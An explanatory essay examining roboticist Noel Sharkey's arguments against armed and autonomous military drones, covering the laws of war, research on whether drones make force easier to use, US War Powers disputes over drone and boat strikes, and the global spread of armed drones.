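# Noel Sharkey's critique of armed drones and the spread of military robots

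## Sharkey and the armed drones of 2007–2011

Noel Sharkey is a computer scientist from Belfast and an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. By 2007, British television viewers already knew him as head judge on *Robot Wars*, a BBC contest between home-built fighting machines. That year he began warning in newspapers, journals and talks that armed drones would spread to many states, make force easier to use, gradually slip out of human control and endanger civilians. In September 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for international limits on such weapons.

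Sharkey had made his academic name in neural networks, not ethics. In the interview *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots* (2010), he described himself as an "ethical mongrel" who did not yet have a coherent moral theory. Public talks and journalists' questions about military robots led him to read the published US plans. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he became aware of the issue in early 2007 and then spent six months reading Air Force documents. He was alarmed by how much the planners expected of artificial intelligence, a field in which he had worked for about thirty years. His concern therefore began with machines that did not yet exist, and he turned to the drones already in use only later.

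### How a drone strike worked

Sharkey's writings focus on two American aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles. The Reaper, which reached Afghanistan in October 2007, carried up to fourteen, or a mixture of missiles and bombs. People flew both aircraft remotely and decided when to fire. A Reaper crew consisted of a pilot and a sensor operator, and *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* examines the psychological toll of both roles. The crews Sharkey wrote about worked from consoles at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, thousands of miles from the people they were watching.

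The aircraft could navigate by itself to the area and search for targets there. The crew studied video from its cameras and decided whether to launch a missile. Because nobody was on board, pilots could take a break while the aircraft stayed in the air around the clock. They could even go home to dinner with their children, as Sharkey remarks in *Killing Made Easy*, a book chapter of 2012. Of the 10,949 missions that Predators and Reapers flew over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008, only 244 included an attack, roughly one in forty-five, according to Air Force figures in the American military paper *Keeping Up with the Drones*.

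The Predator began as a surveillance aircraft. The United States legally reviews every new weapon, but when the Predator was armed with Hellfire missiles, military lawyers held that the combination needed no new review because the aircraft and the missile had each already passed one. Sharkey feared that the military could one day use the same reasoning to field an autonomous robot with an approved gun without reviewing the combination.

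The US armed forces and the CIA, the country's foreign intelligence agency, both fired these missiles. The armed forces flew drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the CIA ran covert strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The US government refused to explain to a UN investigator how the CIA accounted for the people it killed. Both organisations carried out what the military calls "decapitation strikes", the planned killing of suspected insurgent leaders. Sharkey criticises the CIA's strikes most harshly, but the budgets and development plans he cites come mostly from the armed forces.

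### The loop and the laws of war

Sharkey took the phrase "in the loop" from the US military. A human in the loop makes each decision to fire, as the crews in Nevada did. A human on the loop watches the machine make the decisions and can veto them. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, Sharkey (2011) imagined someone who sends in a swarm of drones and may be able to call it off if radio or satellite contact holds.

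An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once it is active, which leaves humans "out of the loop". The nearest existing example Sharkey gave was the BLU-108, an American munition that parachutes towards the ground, fires a rocket to spin itself upwards and releases four small warheads. Each warhead detects a hot object, such as a vehicle engine, checks its shape with a laser and strikes. A person chooses the place but not the vehicle. The warheads reach only about 820 feet in any direction, whereas a mobile robot could go as far as its fuel lasted.

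In practice the first two categories overlap. Sharkey classed every armed drone of the period as in the loop, but he also wrote that an operator's only task was sometimes to decide, in a very short time, whether to veto an attack, which by his own definitions is closer to being on the loop.

Sharkey's legal case rests on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought. Under the rule of distinction, which he also calls discrimination, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. An attacker may therefore target a bus full of enemy soldiers but not one full of schoolchildren. The rule also protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Sharkey (2009) pointed out in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that a programmer could easily write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", but the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not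 a combatant, and no sensor can detect that.

The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks on lawful targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. In Sharkey's examples, a navy may attack an enemy warship even though chaplains and medical staff on board may die, but nobody may wipe out a city to kill one man, even Osama bin Laden. Between those extremes a commander has to judge, and Sharkey insisted that no formula could replace that judgment. He sometimes worded the rule loosely, as a comparison with the advantage "gained". The legal test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it misses its target.

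### From future robots to present drones

Sharkey's first widely read text on military robots was a comment piece in the Guardian in August 2007. He wrote it after three SWORDS, ground robots armed with guns, arrived in Iraq. They seem never to have fired in action, and one explanation, from a US Army official, was that the gun had moved when it should not have. Sharkey wrote about the next step, robots that would choose for themselves whom to kill, and imagined one shooting a little girl because she had pointed her ice cream at it.

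Sharkey had little criticism of human-piloted drones in that article. He mentioned a 2002 Predator strike on a car in Yemen, a CIA operation that killed six suspected members of al-Qaeda, according to Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*. He saw it as an example of human control because pilots 7,000 miles away had made the decision. Working with remote-controlled machines, he wrote, "carries only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike". He acknowledged "inevitable civilian deaths" in the same passage, but treated them as the familiar moral problem of bombing.

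In 2008 Sharkey added a warning that armed robots could be copied. On 27 February he gave a keynote at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and warned of the first steps towards an international robot arms race. The University of Sheffield's announcement, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), quotes him as saying that the weapons would be fairly easy to copy once they were out, and that terrorists might copy them. He put the price of a small drone with GPS guidance and an autopilot at about £250. His main worry was still autonomy. In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, Sharkey (2008) reviewed the published US military plans and noted that all the systems then in use had a human in the loop, "but this is set to change".

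Another paper that year, in RUSI's journal, dealt with distinction. Sharkey expected that for the next twenty-five years military robots would at best resemble the BLU-108, which could sense a target but could not tell an innocent person from a fighter. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who was trying to build the laws of war into robot software, thought machines would be able to make that distinction within the same period, and the two men bet a pint of beer on it.

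In *Death strikes from the sky*, Sharkey (2009) discussed the drones already in service. US forces regarded the Predator and the Reaper as an unprecedented success, but Sharkey saw a danger of "over-trusting and overreaching the technology", above all when it came to protecting innocent people. He called for a fresh look at what distinction and proportionality meant for drones.

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, published the same year, Sharkey explained why proportionality is especially difficult when a human decides. A commander who weighs a target's value against civilian lives must first discount that value by the chance that the target is not there. That chance depends on informants and on everyone who passes their information along, any of whom may be mistaken or lying. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put names on an American assassination list to get rid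 of gambling debts or settle family quarrels. The target's value is also hard to estimate, because the military gain from killing a leader is easy to confuse with the political gain of showing the public at home a success.

Sharkey's example was a CIA strike in Afghanistan in 2002. The Predator's human operators thought a man was bin Laden and fired, killing three people who, according to later reports, were local men collecting scrap metal. Sharkey wanted to show that a robot could not make the calculation, but much of what he found also applied to the operators in Nevada. He still saw a difference in accountability, because a court can try a commander, whereas punishing a robot makes no more sense than threatening a washing machine.

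Sharkey went further in the interview in which he called himself a mongrel. It appeared in November 2010, but he must have given it before ICRAC was founded in September 2009, because he says in it that he would like to set up a committee for robot arms control. He describes a drone strike on a village that was aimed at an al-Qaeda leader and killed a number of children. By his account, senior US officers told a newspaper that they had known the risk to the children was high and had judged the target worth it. DNA tests later showed that the man had not been in the village.

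Sharkey then proposed a test adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, who had asked what rules people would agree on if they did not know their own place in society. In Sharkey's version, a commander would have to weigh the strike without knowing the nationality, religion or ideology of the bystanders. Would the commander make the same calculation after hearing that a party of American schoolchildren might be visiting the village? Sharkey called the idea a preview that needed more work. The test applies to a human officer's decision and does not depend on the weapon being autonomous.

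ICRAC's founders had piloted drones on their agenda from the start. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposes discussing a ban on autonomous weapons and, separately, limits on the range and armament of systems with a human in the loop. A longer statement, which Sharkey and twenty others endorsed in Berlin in 2010, adds limits on how many piloted systems a state may field and how long they can stay in the air. Both are joint texts. Another founder, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, later argued at length for controls on piloted vehicles, as the four founders describe in *Armed military robots* (2013), so the clause on piloted systems may owe more to him than to Sharkey. But Sharkey endorsed it both times, two and three years after writing that remote control raised no new responsibilities.

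In his next paper, *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey described the US plans as moving in stages from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to full autonomy, and he used existing drones to warn about the later stages. Drones had shown how such weapons could extend the range of legally questionable killings by intelligence services. If remote pilots were becoming morally detached from what they did, as critics alleged, autonomous robots would make that detachment worse.

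By the autumn of 2011, Sharkey was bluntly criticizing piloted drones. In the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, he blamed an "illusion of accuracy" for spreading the fighting into places where many civilians were dying. He called the CIA's targeted killings illegal and objected that they gave the victims no chance to surrender or stand trial.

*Killing Made Easy* restates the whole case and presents drones as the latest in a long line of weapons that let people kill from further away. Sharkey reused a good deal of his 2007 material in it, including the girl with the ice cream. He dropped the comparison with a traditional air strike and wrote instead that having a human in the loop makes "very little difference to the collaterally damaged villagers in Waziristan", a region of Pakistan where the CIA's drones had struck repeatedly. He also cited the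 Yemen strike again, this time as an early case in the CIA's campaign of killings.

Throughout those years a person still decided whether to fire, but Sharkey lost confidence that this resolved much of the problem. His 2007 sentence can stand if it means only that a drone crew has the same duties as a bomber crew. His later objections concern how readily commanders trust the pictures from the drones, and what a government will do once it can kill a chosen person in a distant country without risking a pilot.

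### The argument of 2011

Sharkey combined these points into a four-step argument in "The Automation and Proliferation of Military Drones and the Protection of Civilians", a 2011 article in *Law, Innovation and Technology*.

1. Drones make force easier to use. A government that puts none of its own people at risk faces less opposition at home, so it resorts to force sooner and in more places.
2. The weapons spread. Other states see the military advantage and buy, copy or develop drones of their own, perhaps with fewer safeguards.
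3. Human control shrinks. Crews are expensive, human reactions are slow, and one person cannot fly several aircraft at once. Armed forces therefore automate flight first, then the selection of targets, and finally the decision to fire.
4. Civilians bear the harm. Remote crews already kill people by mistake. Machines that can neither tell a civilian from a fighter nor judge when civilian harm is excessive will kill more, and it will be hard to hold anyone responsible.

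## Whether armed drones make it easier to go to war

The first step of the 2011 argument contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that soldiers may kill more readily from a distance. The second is that governments may use force sooner when none of their own people can die. The third is that officials may come to treat drone strikes as something less than war, and therefore exempt from the rules that limit war. In the article, Sharkey asks whether drones make it easier to go to war but does not try to prove that they do. Much of the evidence came later, from other people.

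### Killing at a distance

In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey argued that distance helps soldiers overcome the fear of being killed and the reluctance to kill. The evidence for reluctance comes mostly from infantry. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall interviewed soldiers after combat in the Second World War and concluded that only 15 to 20 per cent of riflemen had been able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledged that critics had sharply attacked Marshall's methods and that the percentages might be wrong, but thought that other battles supported the general finding. At Wissembourg in 1870, French soldiers fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them. Of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the battlefield at Gettysburg, in the American Civil War, 90 per cent were still loaded. Some held several charges, and one soldier had loaded his musket 23 times without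 firing it.

Reluctance to kill is not the only possible explanation for these figures. Frightened or badly trained men also miss, and a soldier killed after loading but before firing leaves a loaded musket behind. The musket with 23 charges is harder to explain that way, although its owner may have panicked rather than decided not to kill.

It is also unclear how psychologically distant drone crews are from their targets. Sharkey took the Gettysburg example from David Grossman, a former US Army officer who writes about killing in war, and Grossman thinks of distance as psychological as well as physical. An artillery crew may be a few miles from people it never sees, while a drone crew is thousands of miles away but can watch the same person for hours before firing. Sharkey reported that the daily switch between battlefield and home was apparently causing a new kind of battle stress. This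 stress is evidence against the idea that killing from a console leaves the killer unharmed, but it doesn't refute the claim, since a crew might fire readily and suffer for it later.

Drone crews do not decide whether their country goes to war. Even if distance makes it easier for them to fire, the argument that drones make governments more willing to go to war needs separate support.

### War without coffins

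The bodies of American soldiers who die abroad come home through Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, in coffins draped with flags. The "Dover test" is the question of how badly those deaths hurt a government's chances at the next election. Sharkey wrote that "body-bag politics" had been a major restraint on US military action since Vietnam, and that a government with robots to send could pass the test much more easily. The argument has three premises:

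1. A government's own casualties restrain it from using force.
2. Drones remove those casualties.
3. Nothing else restrains the government in their place.

Political scientists have argued for decades over how casualties affect public support for war. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, trace the debate to John Mueller, who found that American support for the Vietnam War fell as casualties rose. James Burk found that support for the intervention in Somalia had dropped before the 1993 battle in which eighteen American soldiers died, although many people believe those deaths turned the public against it. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler concluded that casualties reduce support, but that people care more about whether a war is justified and likely to succeed.

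Sharkey's argument may only require that leaders believe the public will not accept casualties. Senior US officials often spoke in interviews of wanting to avoid losing soldiers, and NATO fought the 1999 war over Kosovo without ground troops, hoping to have no casualties at all. Fear of casualties affected how NATO fought but did not stop it from going to war, and it is very hard to show that this fear has ever kept a government out of a war altogether.

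Drones seem to remove casualties among the forces that use them, and two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 show how much this can matter politically. When Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, he evaded capture for six days and his rescue became a major media event. The loss of a Predator that August attracted much less attention. Against an enemy with weak air defences, however, ordinary aircraft had already removed most of the risk. Drones would make the biggest difference against an enemy that can shoot planes down, but the slow, poorly defended drones of Sharkey's period were especially vulnerable there. Sharkey also cited a warning by the legal scholar Paul Kahn that a country fighting without risk to its soldiers may expose its civilians to more terrorism, shifting some of the casualties to them.

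The third premise is the weakest. Sharkey made an exception for "the expense to the taxpayer", and civilian deaths abroad may be another restraint. In an earlier survey experiment that Lawfare discussed, some Americans read about a raid that would cause about 25 US military casualties, while others read about a drone strike that would probably fail or one that would kill civilians. The results suggested that the prospect of civilian deaths reduced support the most. The researcher nevertheless concluded, in a guest post for The American Prospect, that drones could make using force "much easier, and perhaps tempting" for presidents. Civilian deaths can restrain a government only if voters hear about them, and a public that believes drones are precise may not expect any.

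Other critics accept that drones make force easier to use but deny that this is a reason to avoid them. In "Moral Predators" (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to protect their members as far as they can, so it would be wrong to send a pilot into danger when a drone could do the job. Body armour and field hospitals also reduce military deaths, and hardly anyone would withhold them to keep politicians cautious. This is a good answer to anyone who wants pilots to remain at risk for that purpose, but it does not refute Sharkey's prediction. Even if a government owes its soldiers the safest available weapon in a justified war, having that weapon could make it quicker to start an unjustified one.

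Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, likewise rejected the complaint that drones make force "too easy". Anderson called them "a major step forward towards much more discriminating use of violence", a remark that appears in the Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012). If that is right, total harm could fall even as the number of strikes rises, though whether drones spare civilians is a separate dispute.

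Drones might also replace larger operations. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun argued that drones make small wars easier but big ones less likely. Counting strikes cannot settle the matter, because each strike may have replaced a raid or an invasion, or may have happened only because a drone was available. But the technology was not the only influence on the number of strikes. The United States had armed Predators throughout the period from 2007 to 2012, yet by estimates that Walsh and Schulzke collected, it carried out four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007, about 120 in 2010 and 48 in 2012. In 2008 officials began to allow attacks on unidentified armed men who behaved like militants, and they later tightened the rules again.

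### Testing public support

Walsh and Schulzke directly tested the link between drones and public support for attacks. Every participant read an invented news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. One randomly chosen group read that drones would carry out the attack with no risk to American personnel. Another read that crewed aircraft would bomb the camps and that the militants were believed to have no weapons that could hit the planes. The rest read about a paratroop assault. All participants rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again with 1,202 people recruited online.

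Many people in every group supported the attack. In the representative sample, the odds of giving it the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for an attack by paratroopers than for one by drones, after adjustment for factors such as age and party. In the online sample they were 35 to 37 per cent lower. People expected more American casualties from the paratroop assault, but they did not think it less likely to succeed or more likely to kill civilians. That fits Sharkey's explanation. However, there was no reliable difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Americans seem to regard air attacks on a weak enemy as safe whether or not there is a pilot on board. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones were unlikely to change the public's willingness to fight terrorism much.

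Even the modest gap in support between drones and ground troops may partly reflect what people infer from the choice of weapon. Leaders may choose drones for especially dangerous conflicts, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different situation from someone who reads about paratroopers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments that repeated the study, but with the weather determining the choice of weapon. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

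These results weaken the idea that drones make voters more likely to support war. They are less damaging to Sharkey's other suggestion, that citizens "will care a lot less" about what their government does abroad if no bodies come home. Participants in a survey experiment have to read about the attack and form an opinion, but outside the experiment they might never hear of it. A president who expects no one to notice an attack does not need majority support for it.

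### When someone shoots down a drone

Starting to use force is only part of the problem, since a small clash can grow into a war. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later it shot down a crewed Russian jet, and this time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) investigated whether the absence of a crew explains such differences.

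Twenty-eight people with military experience played seven wargames in teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had thirty minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed aircraft with four people on board. None of the drone teams recommended retaliatory military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," and all three of those teams recommended strikes.

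Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Neither the games nor the survey involved the elected leaders who would make the final decision, and both concerned a country that had lost an aircraft. People attacked by armed drones may have lost relatives or soldiers, and the wargames give no reason to expect restraint from them. Lin-Greenberg adds that rivals may shoot down drones more often if retaliation is unlikely, and found support for this in another wargame.

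In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) extends the argument to real crises and contends that drones encourage leaders to use force, but that the resulting operations are less likely to grow into larger conflicts than similar crewed ones. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that countries were "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". This work supports Sharkey's prediction that governments will use force more often, but not the fear that each use will make a larger war more likely.

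Russia's incursions into NATO airspace in 2025 fit this pattern. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Both sides seem to act more freely when there is no pilot on board, and they have avoided war so far. The drone exchanges between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fit less well. Indian strikes had already started the fighting, so drones cannot have made it easier to start, and the two countries later fired missiles at each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire.

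### Strikes that officials do not call war

The CIA's campaign caused a legal dispute even before Libya. In October 2009 Philip Alston, a UN investigator, asked for the legal justification of the strikes. The US government declined to answer his questions, but in 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, replied publicly that American drone strikes "comply with all applicable law, including the laws of war". Alston objected in a report that year that without disclosure, states have "a virtual and impermissible license to kill". Sharkey agreed with Alston that outsiders could not check how officials chose targets or how much evidence they required. Without that information, nobody outside the government can confirm whether Koh was right.

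The government could publish everything and still not answer a legal objection to the strikes. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that drones can be lawful in a combat zone but not outside one, because the laws of war do not apply where there is no war. Defenders of the strikes answered that national security came first, but any other government could use that argument to justify killing people abroad. Sharkey quoted John Canning, a US Navy engineer who had asked in 2005 what would happen when another country copied American robots but "doesn't have the same moral structure we do".

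The dispute over Libya was about American law. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends US forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The law does not define "hostilities", but according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, its drafters chose the word because they considered it broader than "armed conflict".

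The United States joined the NATO intervention in Libya in March 2011 and was still carrying out strikes when the 60 days ended. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, there was little risk of escalation, and the military means, including strikes on air defences and attacks by Predators, were limited. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and so did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which approved bipartisan legislation stating that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities. The Pentagon counted 145 American drone strikes in Libya between April and October.

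Sharkey discussed Libya in the 2011 article, and that case is the best evidence from the period for the legal claim. Drones were only part of the White House argument, and presidents had stretched the law before; the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) lists Reagan's deployment to El Salvador and Clinton's bombing of Kosovo. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, describes another way to stretch it, by treating attacks days apart as separate events so that the 60 days never run out. In Libya, drones added a way to keep attacking without putting crews in danger, when danger to American forces had become part of the legal test.

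The Trump administration made a simpler version of the argument in 2025. On 2 September it began killing people on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorized. By 2 November, the day before the deadline, it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. A senior official then told the Washington Examiner that the law had only ever applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official said the operation consisted of "precise strikes conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles", launched from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans, and therefore did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'".

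This argument depends much more on American safety than the Libya argument did. It also departs from earlier practice. As Just Security points out, presidents of both parties had reported attacks from a safe distance as hostilities, including Clinton's cruise missile strikes in 1998 and Trump's own strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The reasoning would apply to cruise missiles as well as drones, and to any other weapon that the other side cannot counter. The administration also told Congress that it was in an "armed conflict" with the drug cartels, so it was claiming the wartime power to kill while denying that there were hostilities for Congress to limit.

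The boat strikes are strong evidence that officials will treat drone attacks as legally less than war. They are weaker evidence that drones caused the campaign, because the same administration has also used force against Venezuela and its head of state and launched a war against Iran, as Just Security reports. But they undermine one reply to the argument about coffins, that the law could restrain a government when casualties no longer do. If the law applies only when American forces are in danger, it won't restrain attacks with drones that keep those forces out of danger.

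Members of Congress have read the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on the strikes, but the government was still withholding it from the public in November 2026, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. One senator said the opinion was "broad enough to authorize just about anything". In September 2026, senior House Democrats introduced a resolution to end the campaign (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The strikes have continued, and one killed six people on 30 November 2026, almost thirteen months after the 60 days ran out (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026).

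## How armed drones spread, and why their human operators might be removed

American strikes set a legal precedent that other governments could follow once they had armed drones, and Sharkey expected many to acquire them. In the 2011 article, he counted at least 50 countries with drones and described a growing market. He thought China would fill the "hole in the market" left by US export limits. He expected states to arm their drones first and automate them later.

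The figure of 50 covered drones of any kind, most of them unarmed. Sharkey's other counts were just as broad. His *Killing Made Easy* gives 43 countries with military robot programmes, and his 2011 newsletter article gives 51 that had bought or were developing military robots. These numbers measured interest in the technology rather than the ability to carry out a strike.

Sharkey had already warned in 2008 that armed groups would want such weapons too. According to *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity*, he thought robots might soon replace suicide bombers as a standard terrorist weapon, and that amateurs could build autonomous ones from ready-made parts with little skill.

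### Reasons to doubt the forecast

In 2016 two groups of political scientists argued that people were exaggerating the danger. One group, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* that advanced drones would spread slowly. They said that a state needs laboratories, test sites and experience that it cannot easily borrow from other fields to build such drones, and the right organisation and infrastructure to use them. They studied surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

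*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, a shorter version of the argument, concluded that drones were unlikely to promote conflict between countries or redistribute military power. Drones at the time were also easy to stop. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) mentions rifle shots and off-the-shelf software as sufficient countermeasures.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, accepted that armed drones were spreading but expected them to change little between strong states. Low, slow-flying drones survive only against enemies without good air defences, and no aircraft can hold territory. Their journal article, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" and put the number of states with armed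 drones at almost a dozen.

They did expect drones to matter when used against insurgents, by armed groups, and within dictatorships. Troops have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens, and a ruler with drones needs to persuade far fewer people to do so. This view is closer to Sharkey's than it first appears, because he worried more about the people living under drones than about the balance of power.

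### Who has armed drones now

The British campaign group Drone Wars UK counts the countries with large, reusable armed drones, such as the Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed 26, its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) gave 48, and its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, has entries for 54. The latest figure is a little high, because Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its drones from service and Turkish forces may be flying the ones in Somalia. Even so, about as many countries now have large armed drones as had drones of any kind when Sharkey made his forecast. More than 100 have military drones of some sort, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*, which describes exact tracking as almost impossible.

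Sharkey was right about China at first. Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt all acquired Chinese armed drones in the mid-2010s. In Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016), Sarah Kreps described a lower tier of countries whose Chinese-made drones could fly only a few hundred miles from their controllers but were no less deadly. Some customers were disappointed. Jordan put its six up for sale, and a 2019 US military report suggested that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese drone.

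Turkey then took over much of the market. Since the start of 2021 it has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones, while Chinese exports have declined. Sharkey saw the gap left by American restrictions but did not foresee that Turkey would fill most of it.

Iran has exported large armed drones to Russia, and its drones have also appeared in the wars in Ethiopia and Sudan. Turkey has armed the most new countries, but the United States and Iran account for 86 per cent of military drone exports by volume, mostly to opposing sides of the war in Ukraine. These figures come from Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) data, as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*.

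The record partly supports Gilli and Gilli. Building an advanced drone is hard. India gave up its own design after more than a decade, and Indonesia cancelled one after at least seven years. But both countries then ordered foreign drones, and exporters sell much of the support a buyer needs along with the aircraft. Croatia's contract for six Bayraktars, worth about $95 million, included weapons, maintenance and training. Azerbaijan ordered Bayraktars in June 2020 and was using them against Armenian forces that autumn, so soon afterwards that Turkish contractors may have been flying them. Few states can copy the United States' worldwide system of bases and satellite links, but a government fighting rebels in its own territory does not need such a system.

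Horowitz and colleagues have been right more often about large drones, though not always. Ukraine used its Bayraktars extensively against advancing Russian forces in the first months of the 2022 invasion, lost at least eight, and has shown little sign of using them since that August. American officials and Ukrainian pilots argued that Russian air defences would shoot down Reapers too. Azerbaijan's drones, however, had a significant effect on its war with Armenia. By May 2022, 11 of the 22 states known to operate armed drones had used them across a border, and 9 had carried out strikes at home. States can also use these drones at home without carrying out strikes. In June 2026, Albania's drones appeared over a region where people were protesting against a luxury resort.

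### Drones by the million

Gilli and Gilli had asked whether states could manage advanced aircraft, but the war in Ukraine has since made simple ones more important. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of the small kind that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026. At an average of about €3,300 each, an army can afford to lose most of them. The sceptics' point about countermeasures may still be true of any single drone, but it no longer shows that drones matter little between states. Horowitz and colleagues had named swarms of small drones as one development that could prove them wrong.

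The £250 drone Sharkey described in 2008 was a better guide to what followed than the Reaper, although he imagined terrorists using it rather than national armies. Armed groups have used drones too. In October 2016 an inexpensive-looking Islamic State drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish soldiers. According to Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, armed drones played a key role nine years later when the group's West African branch attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, concludes that easier access to drones has given such groups an advantage over African governments.

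Sharkey's prediction about copying explains only part of how armed drones spread, since a friendly state can also supply them to an armed group. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, received 9.1 per cent of Iran's exports of major arms of all kinds between 2021 and 2025, according to SIPRI's *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026). Sharkey's expectation that amateurs would build autonomous weapons has less support, since a cheap drone steered by a person is dangerous enough.

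Export controls have not kept up with armed drones. One-way attack drones increasingly resemble short-range missiles, and SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that existing agreements cover only parts of the problem. No binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones.

### Why a state might remove the operator

Sharkey based the second half of his sequence, from armed to automated, on published plans. The most detailed was the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, from May 2009. Under this plan, automation would begin with tasks such as take-off, landing and refuelling. Later, a swarm of aircraft would carry out "lethal and nonlethal missions at the command of a single pilot". People would be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", while advances in artificial intelligence would allow machines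 to make combat decisions within legal and policy limits. Sharkey thought a British doctrine note of March 2011 followed the same course.

Sharkey saw the number of operators needed as one reason for these plans. Remotely controlled machines need many support staff, and the US forces wanted a single soldier to be able to start a large-scale attack from the ground and the air. One person cannot steer several drones at once. This is a reason to automate flight, but not necessarily the decision to fire. A pilot could leave the flying to software and still approve each attack. But if several drones find targets at the same moment, the pilot must either make some of them wait or approve attacks without looking properly.

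Speed was another reason to remove human operators, because a person cannot keep up with machines that react in a tiny fraction of a second. Speed matters a great deal when two swarms fight or a defender has to stop an incoming missile, but much less in the strikes that Sharkey criticised most, where a crew might watch one house for hours.

Some American officers opposed the change. Colonel Lee Fetterman, who worked on the Army's Future Combat Systems programme and thought highly of the robot he had used to search Afghan caves, said, "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines." Sharkey doubted that officers would keep to such scruples in a hard war, because commanders could appeal to military necessity, the claim that winning or saving one's own soldiers requires an act that an army would otherwise avoid.

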